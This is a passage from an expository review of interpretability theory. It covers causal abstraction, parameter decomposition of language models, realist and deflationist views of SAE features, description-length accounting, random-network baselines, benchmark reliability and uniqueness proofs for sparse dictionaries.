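Geiger, Harding and Icard accept much of this result. They grant that a network implements every algorithm for which there is a suitable map, since we can use such a map to control the network. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation, because we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we have not tried.

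Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. We would expect her to succeed with arrows pointing up or down too. The explanation supports this prediction only if arrows affect the same inner variable as faces did. A map that merely fits the old cases doesn't show that they do, and flexible maps have failed on new names.

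Another reason to favour linear maps, which doesn't depend on anyone's interests, is that a layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily read a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. But they do not treat linearity as a general rule, and they expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task. Some small recurrent networks, for example, store a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position, so no fixed direction represents "the third symbol is B".

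This brings back some of the investigator's choice. The class of maps is easier to justify, because facts about how layers use their inputs can support one class over another. The range of new cases is harder to justify without mentioning a purpose. If a map works for English names but fails for Turkish ones, whether that is a serious fault depends on what we want to predict. Once we have fixed the maps and the test cases, the accuracy is a fact about the network, whatever we hoped to find. Pattern realists say much the same about patterns.

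Restricting the maps does not guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues used no rotations and still found many perfect maps, although they could divide a neuron's activations in any way that worked.

Errors raise a further difficulty. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for comparing pairs, except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. We would naturally say that it misrepresents that pair, but a second algorithm with the exception built in fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can talk about misrepresentation here only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to one that fits better. A realist who wants to say that a model can be wrong about something therefore needs a reason beyond causal fit for that preference.

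### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a model's weights, instead of its activation vectors, in an attempt to find the model's own parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced one such method, argues for looking in the weights because a network's mechanisms gradually form there during training.

In the original method, every component was as large as the whole model, which took too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more practical by using much smaller subcomponents. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026) then extended it to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

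A weight matrix $W$ turns an incoming activation vector $x$ into $Wx$. The method approximates $W$ as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where subcomponent $c$ takes the dot product of $x$ with $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. So $v_c$ is a direction that the layer reads, and $u_c$ is a direction that it writes to. In the imaginary drawing network, we would hope to find subcomponents that read size or tail length, since no weights are specific to giraffes.

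There are many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the training procedure favours sets in which only a few subcomponents matter for any one token. A separate network estimates how much each subcomponent matters for each token. The procedure then turns the unimportant ones down or off in various combinations and penalises any change in the model's output. It picks some combinations at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible.

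Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this prevents feature splitting. Suppose a parameter decomposition replaced one broad subcomponent with ten narrow ones that each do its full job in one context. For any token, nine of them would count as unimportant. But the procedure also tests combinations in which some of those nine stay on, and their contributions would make the output far too large.

The experiment supported the argument. The main decomposition could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the available number from half to four times that maximum, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Reconstruction and sparsity also stayed about the same. In two comparison methods that, like SAEs, learn dictionaries of latents, the number of latents in use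 grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

Realists had hoped to get this kind of result from very wide SAEs, a count that stabilizes without the investigator choosing it. It is better evidence than agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, because the procedure tests every candidate against the model's output. However, a stable count does not by itself show that the runs found the same subcomponents, and the strength of the penalties could still affect the count.

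Many of the subcomponents are also interpretable. In one attention layer, a subcomponent that responds to the word "it" interacts with another that responds to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Most subcomponents in that layer are spread over several attention heads, the units into which engineers divide such a layer, so the method does not divide the layer the way the architecture does. Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand, changing how the model predicts words for emotions.

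The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model. The original has a prediction loss of 2.71, where lower is better. Keeping only the subcomponents that matter for each token gives a loss of 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cut-off, about what the model had achieved after 8% to 12% of its training. A deliberate search can also find damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. After 20 steps of search, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of the distance between predictions, and after 160 steps it differed by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but this result makes it hard to claim that the unimportant subcomponents can be turned off in any combination.

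The method also still depends on the investigator's choices. The loss has five terms, each with its own coefficient, and the simplicity requirement depends on what we count as simple. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that they have chosen the best terms. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another method that looks for directions in the space of weights, but it tries to reconstruct gradients instead of the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a reader must accept that networks outside toy examples have true mechanisms before treating any components as candidates for them.

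### What interventions can tell apart

Another response to these difficulties is to claim less. Joshi and colleagues argue that identifiability concerns what we can recover from the available evidence, not which entities exist. The evidence narrows the explanations to an equivalence class, a set that our observations and interventions cannot tell apart. Investigators should therefore state which interventions they used and which alternative explanations remain open.

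They use "affordance", a term borrowed from psychology, to mean what an investigator can discover by interacting with a system. Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. An investigator can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can with a magnet. Similarly, we cannot tell whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic if the two always change together in our examples.

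Joshi and some of her co-authors had earlier designed an autoencoder for this purpose. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in one or more unknown concepts. If the pairs are diverse enough, a theorem guarantees that it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale, and an investigator doesn't have to guess the number of concepts in advance. If every pair changes sentiment and topic together, however, it recovers a mixture of the two.

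This proposal makes claims about features easier to test and less dependent on the investigator's imagination. Which variables a given set of interventions can separate, and which relationships stay the same, are facts about the model. More interventions may reveal finer distinctions, as the magnet did. A realist could say that a model's own variables are those we would find with every possible intervention. This idea is realistic for software because we can change any number in the network.

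"Every possible intervention" has no definite meaning until we say what counts as an intervention. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the two-pair task that computes the answer from all four inputs in a single step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses that record. They show that one can translate this circuit into the two-step circuit, which compares each pair and then compares the results. But changing the outcome of the first comparison requires replacing the rule that produces the answer, because overwriting the unused record would not affect it. The circuit therefore implements the two-step algorithm if investigators may replace rules, but not if they may only overwrite values.

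A realist has a fair case for the stricter standard. When a network runs, the values that later layers receive change from one input to the next while the rules stay fixed, so overwriting values is closer to normal operation. The standard would exclude many contrived maps, but not all the rivals that Méloux and colleagues found, since their interchange interventions only copied activations from one run to another.

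### Treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis

Investigators usually decide whether to study neurons, latents, attention heads or circuits before they start. Hu and colleagues recommend treating that decision as a hypothesis. If a single latent seems to explain a behaviour, the investigator should check whether the rest of the activation vector could support the behaviour without it, and if a population of neurons seems responsible, whether a few of them would be enough. The answer may differ between behaviours, even in the same model.

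They also warn against inferring what a component does from the effect of damaging it. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden loss of input had disrupted other regions that could function without it. Similarly, later parts of a language model can partly make up for a missing attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. The size of an effect therefore depends on both the component and how the rest of the model responds.

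To support a claim about a component's role, an investigator should state what operation it performs and predict which later quantities will change and which will not. An interchange intervention can test such predictions. Copying the wrong value of $B_1$ into a network should reverse its answer in exactly the cases where the algorithm's answer would reverse, rather than just make its answers worse. Steering a model with a latent and seeing more text on the expected subject is a much weaker test, because many mechanisms could produce that result.

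Hu and colleagues suggest repeating the process to see what stays the same when other things change. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm remained fairly consistent across training and model sizes, although different components carried it out. If that is common, realists may have been looking for privileged variables at the wrong level, and the stable ones could belong to the algorithm rather than to any list of latents. Realists would then need a way to choose between algorithms that fit the same network equally well.

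## Features as interest-relative patterns or as an interpreter's gloss, 2014 to 2026

Pattern realists can accept several algorithms or dictionaries that fit a network equally well, as long as each captures a real regularity. But they need to explain what would make a proposed feature unreal, because we would learn nothing about a dictionary from a view that accepted all of them. Content deflationists focus on labels instead. They think the everyday meaning in a label such as "Arabic" comes from the person giving the explanation, even if the activity behind the label is real.

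### What a pattern realist claims about a latent

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script in a small language model. A pattern realist who calls Arabic script a feature of that model means that recording the latent's activity shortens the description of the model's activation vectors by more bits than including the latent adds. She also expects the latent to be active on new Arabic text and the model to write Arabic when someone holds the latent at a high value. Any of these claims could be false, regardless of who is asking.

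The investigator's purpose matters earlier, when she decides what to describe. She picks a layer, a body of text and an acceptable amount of error. She also decides whether to measure error in the activation vectors or in the model's predictions, since some variation in the vectors may have no effect on later layers. Once she has made these choices and settled on a way to count bits, it is a matter of fact which of two dictionaries gives the shorter description. Similarly, the distance between two towns depends on whether we drive or fly, but it is a matter of fact once we have chosen.

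This differs from instrumentalism, though the two can sound alike. Instrumentalism treats a theory as a tool for prediction and control and takes no view on whether the things it describes exist. Suppose that adding a certain direction makes a model write more formally, but activation vectors never vary along that direction on ordinary text. An instrumentalist could call it the formality feature because adding it makes the writing more formal. A pattern realist would say that the model responds regularly to the intervention but does not represent formality this way when processing ordinary text. She would also say that the latent for base64 strings that decode into ordinary text captured a real pattern before anyone had a use for it.

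Williams and colleagues defend a related pluralism. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition and point out that researchers often treat feature splitting as a problem because they assume that such a decomposition exists. Biologists study both the firing of a neuron and the ion channels that produce it, without treating either as the only real mechanism. Which level matters most depends on the aim, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

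The biological example supports less pluralism than it might seem to. Ion channels explain why a neuron fires, so a description of the channels fits together with a description of the firing. Two dictionaries of the same width trained with different seeds are rival descriptions of the same vectors at the same level. Neither explains the other, so we need some other reason to think both are right.

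### Sparse autoencoders as a way to compress

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) count bits for sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries, much as Dennett did for frames of dots. They imagine someone sending a model's activation vectors to a friend who will tolerate a certain amount of error. The sender transmits the decoder once and the latents' activations for each vector. The best SAE is the one that gives the shortest total message while keeping the error within the limit, which they call a minimum-description-length SAE, or MDL-SAE.

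If a dictionary has $D$ latents, $L_0$ of them active on average, and each activation takes $B$ bits, one vector takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits, because the sender must say which latents are active as well as how strongly. A public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents with about 65 active at a time. At 7 bits per activation, it needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the vector's 768 coordinates directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but that figure multiplies two terms that the formula adds. The correct figure is about 2,006, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

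These figures exclude the decoder, whose 25,000 directions take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The SAE's savings exceed that after about 39,000 tokens. A dictionary with a latent for every possible passage would need a decoder too large for its savings ever to match. Counting the decoder therefore limits the dictionary's width, which the ordinary SAE loss does not do. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the vectors while the alternatives lose nothing.

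They tried the method on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments or dense patterns. The widest and sparsest learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Bricken and colleagues had found that dictionaries with a lower information total did not generally have more understandable latents, but they had compared dictionaries with different errors. Fixing the error may explain some of the improvement, though digits are also much simpler than language.

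### Six latents or nine

Leask and colleagues' example of three colours and three shapes shows that counting bits can settle some questions but not others. Their six-latent dictionary needs two active latents per object, while their nine-latent dictionary needs one. If all nine combinations are equally common and every active latent has strength 1, the sender only has to specify which latents are active.

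With the six latents, the sender picks one of three colours and one of three shapes, which takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 \approx 3.17$ bits. With the nine, the sender picks one of nine combinations, which takes $\log_2 9$ bits, the same length, because the two messages carry the same information. Counting active latents favours the nine, but the count doesn't include the extra bits needed to choose one item from nine rather than one from three.

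If each direction has 768 coordinates at 8 bits each, the three extra latents add 18,432 bits to the larger dictionary. The six-latent dictionary therefore gives the shorter total description for any number of objects.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Bits per object, one choice per group of exclusive latents | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Bits per object, separate code for each latent | 5.51 | 4.53 |
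| Bits for the dictionary | 36,864 | 55,296 |

The third row makes this result less secure. Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people can understand each latent without knowing what the others are doing, which they call independent additivity. They infer that a message's length is the sum of the lengths for the separate latents. The sender must then answer "is it red?", "is it blue?" and so on separately, without using the fact that a red object is never blue. Each of the six colour and shape latents is active a third of the time and takes 0.918 bits, for a total of 5.51. Each of the nine combinations is active a ninth of the time and takes 0.503 bits, for a total of 4.53. The combinations now save 0.98 bits per object, which makes up for the larger dictionary after about 18,800 objects.

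So description length favours the six only if the code can use the fact that colours exclude one another. Both calculations use the same data and the same two dictionaries, but their results differ because of a requirement about how people will read the latents. Purpose therefore affects the result. A privileged-variable realist could reject the requirement, since the model does not need latents that people can read one at a time.

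The comparison also depends on the data. Suppose each colour has a different usual shape, shared by 80% of the objects of that colour, and the other two shapes account for 10% each. The nine latents now need only 2.51 bits per object. The six still need 3.17 if the sender encodes colour and shape separately, so the nine use fewer bits in total after about 27,800 objects. The six can also reach 2.51 bits if the sender's code for shape depends on the colour, but the receiver then can't decode the shape without first decoding the colour.

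Ayonrinde and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing two dictionaries for a pair of properties, A and B. The first has one latent for each property. The second has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, and always has fewer active latents on average. If each property is present on 10% of inputs and the two are independent, the first dictionary uses 0.938 bits per input and the second uses 0.954. If the properties are equally common but half of the inputs with A also have B, the second uses 0.859 bits, fewer than the first.

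The same accounting can justify a hierarchy of latents, which Dorrell found the usual SAE objective rules out. If half of all inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds, a sender can transmit "animal" first and "bird" only when it applies. This takes 1.5 bits per input, compared with 1.62 for separate latents for birds and other animals. A general latent can therefore be useful even if it makes the code less sparse.

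### Everyday content as a gloss

None of these calculations uses the words "red" or "square". We could replace every label with a number without lengthening the message. Content deflationists take this as a clue to what labels are for. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Frances Egan, who set it out in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and developed it in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020) and the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

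Egan starts from theories that explain an ability by the mathematical function a mechanism computes. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage smooths an array of light intensities and then computes a second derivative, whose zeros mark the places where intensity changes sharply. In our surroundings, those places are often the edges of objects, so we say that the mechanism detects edges. But it would compute the same function in a world where sharp changes in light had some other cause. Egan therefore counts the function as part of the theory of the mechanism and treats talk of edges as a gloss that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain.

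She accepts that internal representations are real structures that take part in a computation, and that an investigator can be wrong about which structures they are. She denies that any natural relation, such as causation or correlation, gives a structure its everyday content regardless of what we want to explain. Her claim about the structures separates her from an instrumentalist, who would take no view on the mechanism.

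A deflationist could describe the Arabic latent without using the word "Arabic". The encoder takes a weighted sum of an activation vector's coordinates and replaces negative results with zero. Adding the latent's direction to the activation vector raises the probability of certain tokens. The label "Arabic" then describes what those tokens have in common. An engineer debugging the tokenizer might instead label the latent by the range of character codes it responds to, and the mathematics would be the same under either label.

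An SAE complicates this division. Its encoder is the investigator's tool, so the language model does not necessarily compute the same function. A deflationist who wants to attribute the mathematics to the model still needs evidence of how later layers use the vector. Deflationism therefore does not settle whether one dictionary is privileged. Someone could hold that a model has a single correct set of variables and that all their everyday labels are gloss.

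### A realist account of content

Nicholas Shea defends a more realist view in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He ties the content of an internal state to the tasks a system performs. Roughly, an outcome counts as a task if the system produces it reliably across a range of circumstances and a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised it because of its effects. The state represents a condition in the world if its relation to that condition, often a correlation, helps explain how the system performs the task. The history and the correlation are facts whether or not anybody interprets the system.

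On this account, training could give a latent's direction its content. Suppose the direction correlates with Arabic script, later layers use it to predict Arabic words, and training strengthened this use because it improved the predictions. The content then explains the model's failures as well as its successes. If the direction is also active on Persian, which uses a similar script, and the model wrongly predicts Arabic words, we can say that the model has mistaken Persian for Arabic.

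But that explanation assumes that the direction represents the Arabic language and not the script. If it represents the script, it was accurate for the Persian passage, and the mistake came later. If the training text contained hardly any Persian, both correlations would explain the model's success about equally well. An investigator can use Shea's approach to work out which facts to look for, but those facts might not be enough to choose between the two labels. Egan could say that we choose the label that suits the question we are asking.

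The deeper disagreement is over what counts as a task. Natural selection gives a frog that snaps at flies the fairly clear task of getting food. The first stage of a language model's training rewards only predicting the next token. Recognising a language or a legal concept may help with that, but we are the ones who single it out as a task. A realist can fairly reply that the means matter too, because training also stabilised whatever intermediate steps made good predictions possible. But the contents this reply supports may be closer to "text that tends to continue in this way" than to the everyday property named in the feature's label.

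This dispute affects how researchers run experiments. As Williams and colleagues explain, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned criteria from theories of content into tests for neural networks. She argued that one popular method, which repeatedly removes directions that predict a property, cannot show whether a model used that property or something that accompanies it. Other theories base content on structure, holding that a set of internal states represents a domain if the relations among the states match the relations within the domain. A researcher who accepts such a theory would study many latents together, because she would learn little from a label for a single latent.

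### Real patterns in grammar

Linguists have had a similar argument about whether grammar is real in a language model. It started with *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), in which Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models learn a good deal of grammatical structure but do not replace linguistic theory. The paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 25 commentaries.

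Grammatical structure is easy to miss in GPT-2's probabilities. The model gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$. The grammatical string "The ancient crustaceans expired" gets only about $2^{-55}$ because its words are rarer, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable. A better test keeps everything else constant and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". In all but a few cases of this kind, GPT-2 gives the grammatical verb the higher probability. As with Dennett's frame in hexadecimal digits, the pattern was already there, but finding it took a suitable comparison.

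In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that linguistic structures are real patterns in Dennett's sense. On this view, a theory of grammar can be true of what speakers or models do even if no single circuit corresponds to it. They report that Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman, co-author of the stricter definition of real patterns, questioned whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. Nefdt and Ladyman also suggested that the analogy with the Game of Life was backwards, because simple rules produce complicated patterns there, whereas Futrell and Mahowald put a tidy theory on top of a messy mechanism.

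Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably no item in the head consistently corresponds to that belief. Attributing it to them still supports good predictions. Futrell and Mahowald could also have cited Dennett's noisy frames, which show a simple pattern in messy data.

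The question about location is harder to dismiss, because it concerns which data we are compressing. A rule that shortens a description of English sentences shows a pattern in English. To find a pattern in a model's activity, we must shorten a description of its activation vectors or of how it responds to interventions. The same rule might do both, but success with sentences does not guarantee success with vectors. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, judge the models instead by whether they capture the modal structure of language, which is roughly what could or could not be said as well as what people have actually said.

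Another commentator, Raphaël Millière, is sympathetic to real patterns but thinks Futrell and Mahowald undersell mechanistic interpretability, which can show in detail which algorithms a model uses for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm but doubt the answers will be so clean. They note that overly flexible methods can find structure that isn't there, and think we may have to accept "shades of gray". The many perfect explanations of small XOR networks support their caution. Even so, if a grammatical rule predicts a model's sentences but no intervention on the model's activity has the effect the rule would suggest, we have found a pattern in its output but no evidence yet of a feature inside it.

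### Interpretable latents in random networks

A critic can object that every latent will look like a real pattern to someone if investigators may pick the data, the tolerance and the purpose, and if people can find a meaning in almost any set of passages. Some linguists make a similar complaint about neural networks as models of language, comparing them to Ptolemy's planetary epicycles. Enough circles on circles can approximate any path, so a good fit is very little evidence that the model is right.

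Compression answers part of this objection. Epicycles that can fit any path need a long list of numbers to specify a complicated one, and beyond some point the list is as long as the observations. But few researchers measure a latent's contribution to description length. They usually use automated interpretability, in which a language model labels the latent and researchers test whether the label predicts which other passages or tokens will activate it.

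Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high interpretability scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. One random version was the model before training. In another, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a third, they did the same but kept the trained vector for each token. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

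Scores for descriptions of latents were near chance in the control, but in the random networks they were often close to the trained model's, especially for larger models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. Someone who saw only these numbers for a random network might therefore conclude that an SAE had found features in it, even though the network had learned nothing.

The latents themselves differed between the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later latents respond to more abstract properties. In the random networks, it stayed low because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Such a latent gets a high score because a description like "fires on the word *river*" is easy to write and predicts its activity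 well.

Pattern realists can still count these latents as real. Heap and colleagues consider two explanations and leave the choice open. Words recur in text, and random weights may preserve some of that regularity for the SAE to find. Alternatively, random networks may make their inputs sparser. In either case, the activation vectors contain a regularity that training did not put there, so it is not evidence of what the model learned.

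Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a randomised network, which serves as a null model. If a latent for Arabic script scores no higher than one from a random network, its score gives no reason to credit training. The choice of null model also depends on the investigator's question. Comparing with a network that keeps the trained token vectors tests what the later layers learned, while comparing with a fully random one also tests what the model learned about individual words. Choosing a null model still makes a claim about a latent stricter, because it specifies in advance what result would count against the claim.

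Interventions can further test whether a latent that responds to a word also helps the network use that word sensibly. A latent in a random network can respond to a word without helping in this way, because the network makes very poor predictions. Deflationists can also draw on this fact, since a gloss is supposed to help explain an ability and a random network has no linguistic ability to explain.

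### Choosing a dictionary by its usefulness

In 2025, many interpretability researchers began to judge methods by whether they helped with a practical task, and became less interested in these disputes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) lists some of the disappointing results. Subhash Kantamneni and others found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Zhengxuan Wu and others found that steering a model with SAEs worked less well than prompting. A Google DeepMind team had similar trouble with a safety-related task and announced that it was deprioritizing SAE research.

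This pragmatic turn was a change in research strategy. A privileged-variable realist could support it on the grounds that SAEs were failing to find the right variables, and a deflationist on the grounds that the labels had never been part of the mechanism. It especially matters to a pattern realist, who says that purpose should guide the choice of dictionary and so needs to know which dictionary serves a given purpose better.

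Chanin examined the tests researchers use to decide this, which come from a widely used collection called SAEBench. Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled property using only a few latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off latents associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one category damages that category's classifier without damaging the others.

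He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation was about 0.2% of the average score for a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and 23% for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents switched off. He also followed four SAEs through training. When he switched off 500 latents, scores on both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

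Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, then built an ideal dictionary from 4,096 of the true features, with exactly the right activations. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal scored this dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing agreed much better with the true features. But when it used 16 latents to detect a single feature, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

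The experimenters built a true dictionary into these artificial data, so this check uses a privileged-variable realist's standard. A pattern realist could object that a dictionary can be useful without matching the true one. The other failures are harder for her to dismiss, because a test is little help in choosing a dictionary, whatever it measures, if its score for the same dictionary changes substantially from one run to the next.

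The disagreement between tests is also weak evidence for her view, which predicts that different purposes will favour different dictionaries. Chanin found that the tests' rankings agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for four variants of one design. On several tests, a different variant came out best with each of three training seeds, so much of the disagreement was noise. Only seven of the 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction.

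Chanin also cites a 2026 experiment by Anton Korznikov and others in which random features did as well as trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Benchmark scores, like feature labels, therefore need to be checked against a null model. To show that one dictionary suits a purpose better than another, a pattern realist would have to name the task, repeat the comparison with several training seeds, and include random features and the best non-SAE method as baselines.

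## Proofs and tests that one dictionary is privileged, 2003 to 2026

A proof might establish which dictionary is right, which a benchmark cannot do if its ranking changes from run to run. Under some conditions, only one dictionary can describe a set of vectors sparsely. Mathematicians were looking for these conditions well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, because sparse codes are also useful for images and sound.

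### When a known dictionary gives only one code

The easier version of the problem assumes that we already know the dictionary and only want to find which of its directions make up a given vector. David Donoho and Michael Elad published a paper on this in 2003, which Dorrell cites among the early work on sparse codes with a fixed dictionary. A short argument shows when the answer is unique. Write the dictionary as a matrix $D$ with one column per direction, and suppose that two codes $u$ and $v$, each with at most $k$ active directions, give the same vector. Then

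$$Du=Dv,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D(u-v)=0.$$

The difference $u-v$ involves at most $2k$ directions. If every set of $2k$ directions in the dictionary is independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others, then $u-v$ must be zero, so the two codes are the same.

Hillar and Sommer call this the spark condition in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). A dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can satisfy it. For random dictionaries with $m$ directions, the number of dimensions only has to grow in proportion to $k\log(m/k)$.

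Dictionary A, the hand-made set of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, satisfies the condition for $k=1$ because any two of its directions are independent. It fails for $k=2$ because the three directions sum to zero, so $2a_1+a_2$, for example, can also be written as $a_1-a_3$. An SAE could not produce the second code because its activations cannot be negative, but the general condition does not require nonnegative activations.

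### When the data determine the dictionary

An SAE has to find both the directions and their activations. Hillar and Sommer proved that the data can determine both. Their proof assumes that the true dictionary meets the spark condition and that the data include enough vectors from every combination of $k$ directions. Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every vector from $k$ directions matches the true one, except for the order and scale of its directions.

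Their proof for $k=1$ is easy to follow in the plane. Let the data be the three vectors $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and let a rival dictionary have three directions and use one at a time. The rival must have a direction along each of the three lines on which the data lie. No direction can lie along two of these lines, so the rival's three directions match those of A.

Turning dictionary A through 60 degrees gives dictionary B, whose directions are A's directions reversed: $b_1=-a_3$, $b_2=-a_2$ and $b_3=-a_1$. Hillar and Sommer allow negative activations, so they would count B as A with the signs changed rather than as a counterexample. For an SAE, B is a distinct alternative to A. But B needs two active latents to rebuild $a_1$, so these data rule it out if only one latent may be active at a time.

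When more than one direction is active in each vector, the data determine the plane or higher-dimensional space that each combination fills, and overlaps between combinations isolate single directions. If "tree" occurs with "sidewalk" in some vectors and with "river" in others, the two planes meet in one line, which is the direction for "tree". If "tree" occurs only with "sidewalk", no overlap isolates its direction.

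The proof therefore needs a lot of data. Ten directions with two active at a time give 45 pairs, and three random vectors from each pair, or 135 in all, are enough. By the same formula, a dictionary with 4,096 directions and 32 active at a time would need more than $10^{81}$ vectors. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but no collection of text could include every combination of 32 directions.

### The atomic postulate

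Those results compare dictionaries of equal size and sparsity, but investigators don't know either number for a language model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, October 2026) proved a broader result.

They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that a model has $M$ directions, which they call atoms, and that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of them, with no negative activations. The atoms must also stay well apart. For some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, every list of activations $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, negative ones included, must satisfy

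$$\lVert Dv\rVert_2\ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert_2 .$$

This is a stronger version of the spark condition because it rules out combinations that nearly cancel as well as those that cancel exactly. For two atoms, it limits their cosine similarity to $1-\gamma^2$, or 0.75 if $\gamma=0.5$.

The theorem also requires richness. For every set of $K$ atoms, some inputs must activate exactly those atoms, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting vectors.

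Peng and colleagues prove that any other dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly and keeps its directions apart needs at least $K$ active directions for some input. If it has the same $M$ and $K$, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than $M$ directions, some input needs at least $2K$ of them. For a model with a million atoms and $K=64$, a dictionary with one fewer direction would need at least 128 active directions for some input, up from a maximum of 64. Peng and colleagues call $K$ the description length, although it counts active directions, not bits.

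For $K=1$, the doubling is obvious. If every atom occurs alone and there are fewer directions than atoms, some atom has no direction of its own and needs at least two. The general proof extends this idea, using richness to show that each atom is a sum of a few of the rival's directions, its ingredients. Because the atoms are independent, any group of up to $2K$ atoms has at least as many ingredients as atoms. If the rival never uses $2K$ directions at once, any $K$ atoms have fewer than $2K$ ingredients in total. Peng and colleagues show that these two facts about small groups are enough to assign every atom a different ingredient, so the rival must have at least $M$ directions.

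A further theorem on larger cuts implies that, for almost every choice of atoms in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer directions would need at least 309 of them active at once on some input.

Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the theorems in their final form and have published versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the postulate, but it doesn't show that the postulate is true of any model. They concede that one might even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

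### The word "sidewalktree"

To explain why atoms should be preferred, Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk out of the window every day. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". This vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and it would take two words to describe a lone tree instead of one.

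This argument works only if we count the longest description rather than the average one. Suppose the tree and the sidewalk appear together on 90 days and the tree appears alone on 10. Describing all 100 days takes 190 words with the ordinary pair and 110 with the invented pair, so the invented pair scores better on the usual measure of sparsity, which is an average. The invented pair fails when a sidewalk appears without a tree, since neither word can describe that. The argument therefore depends on that combination appearing, which richness guarantees.

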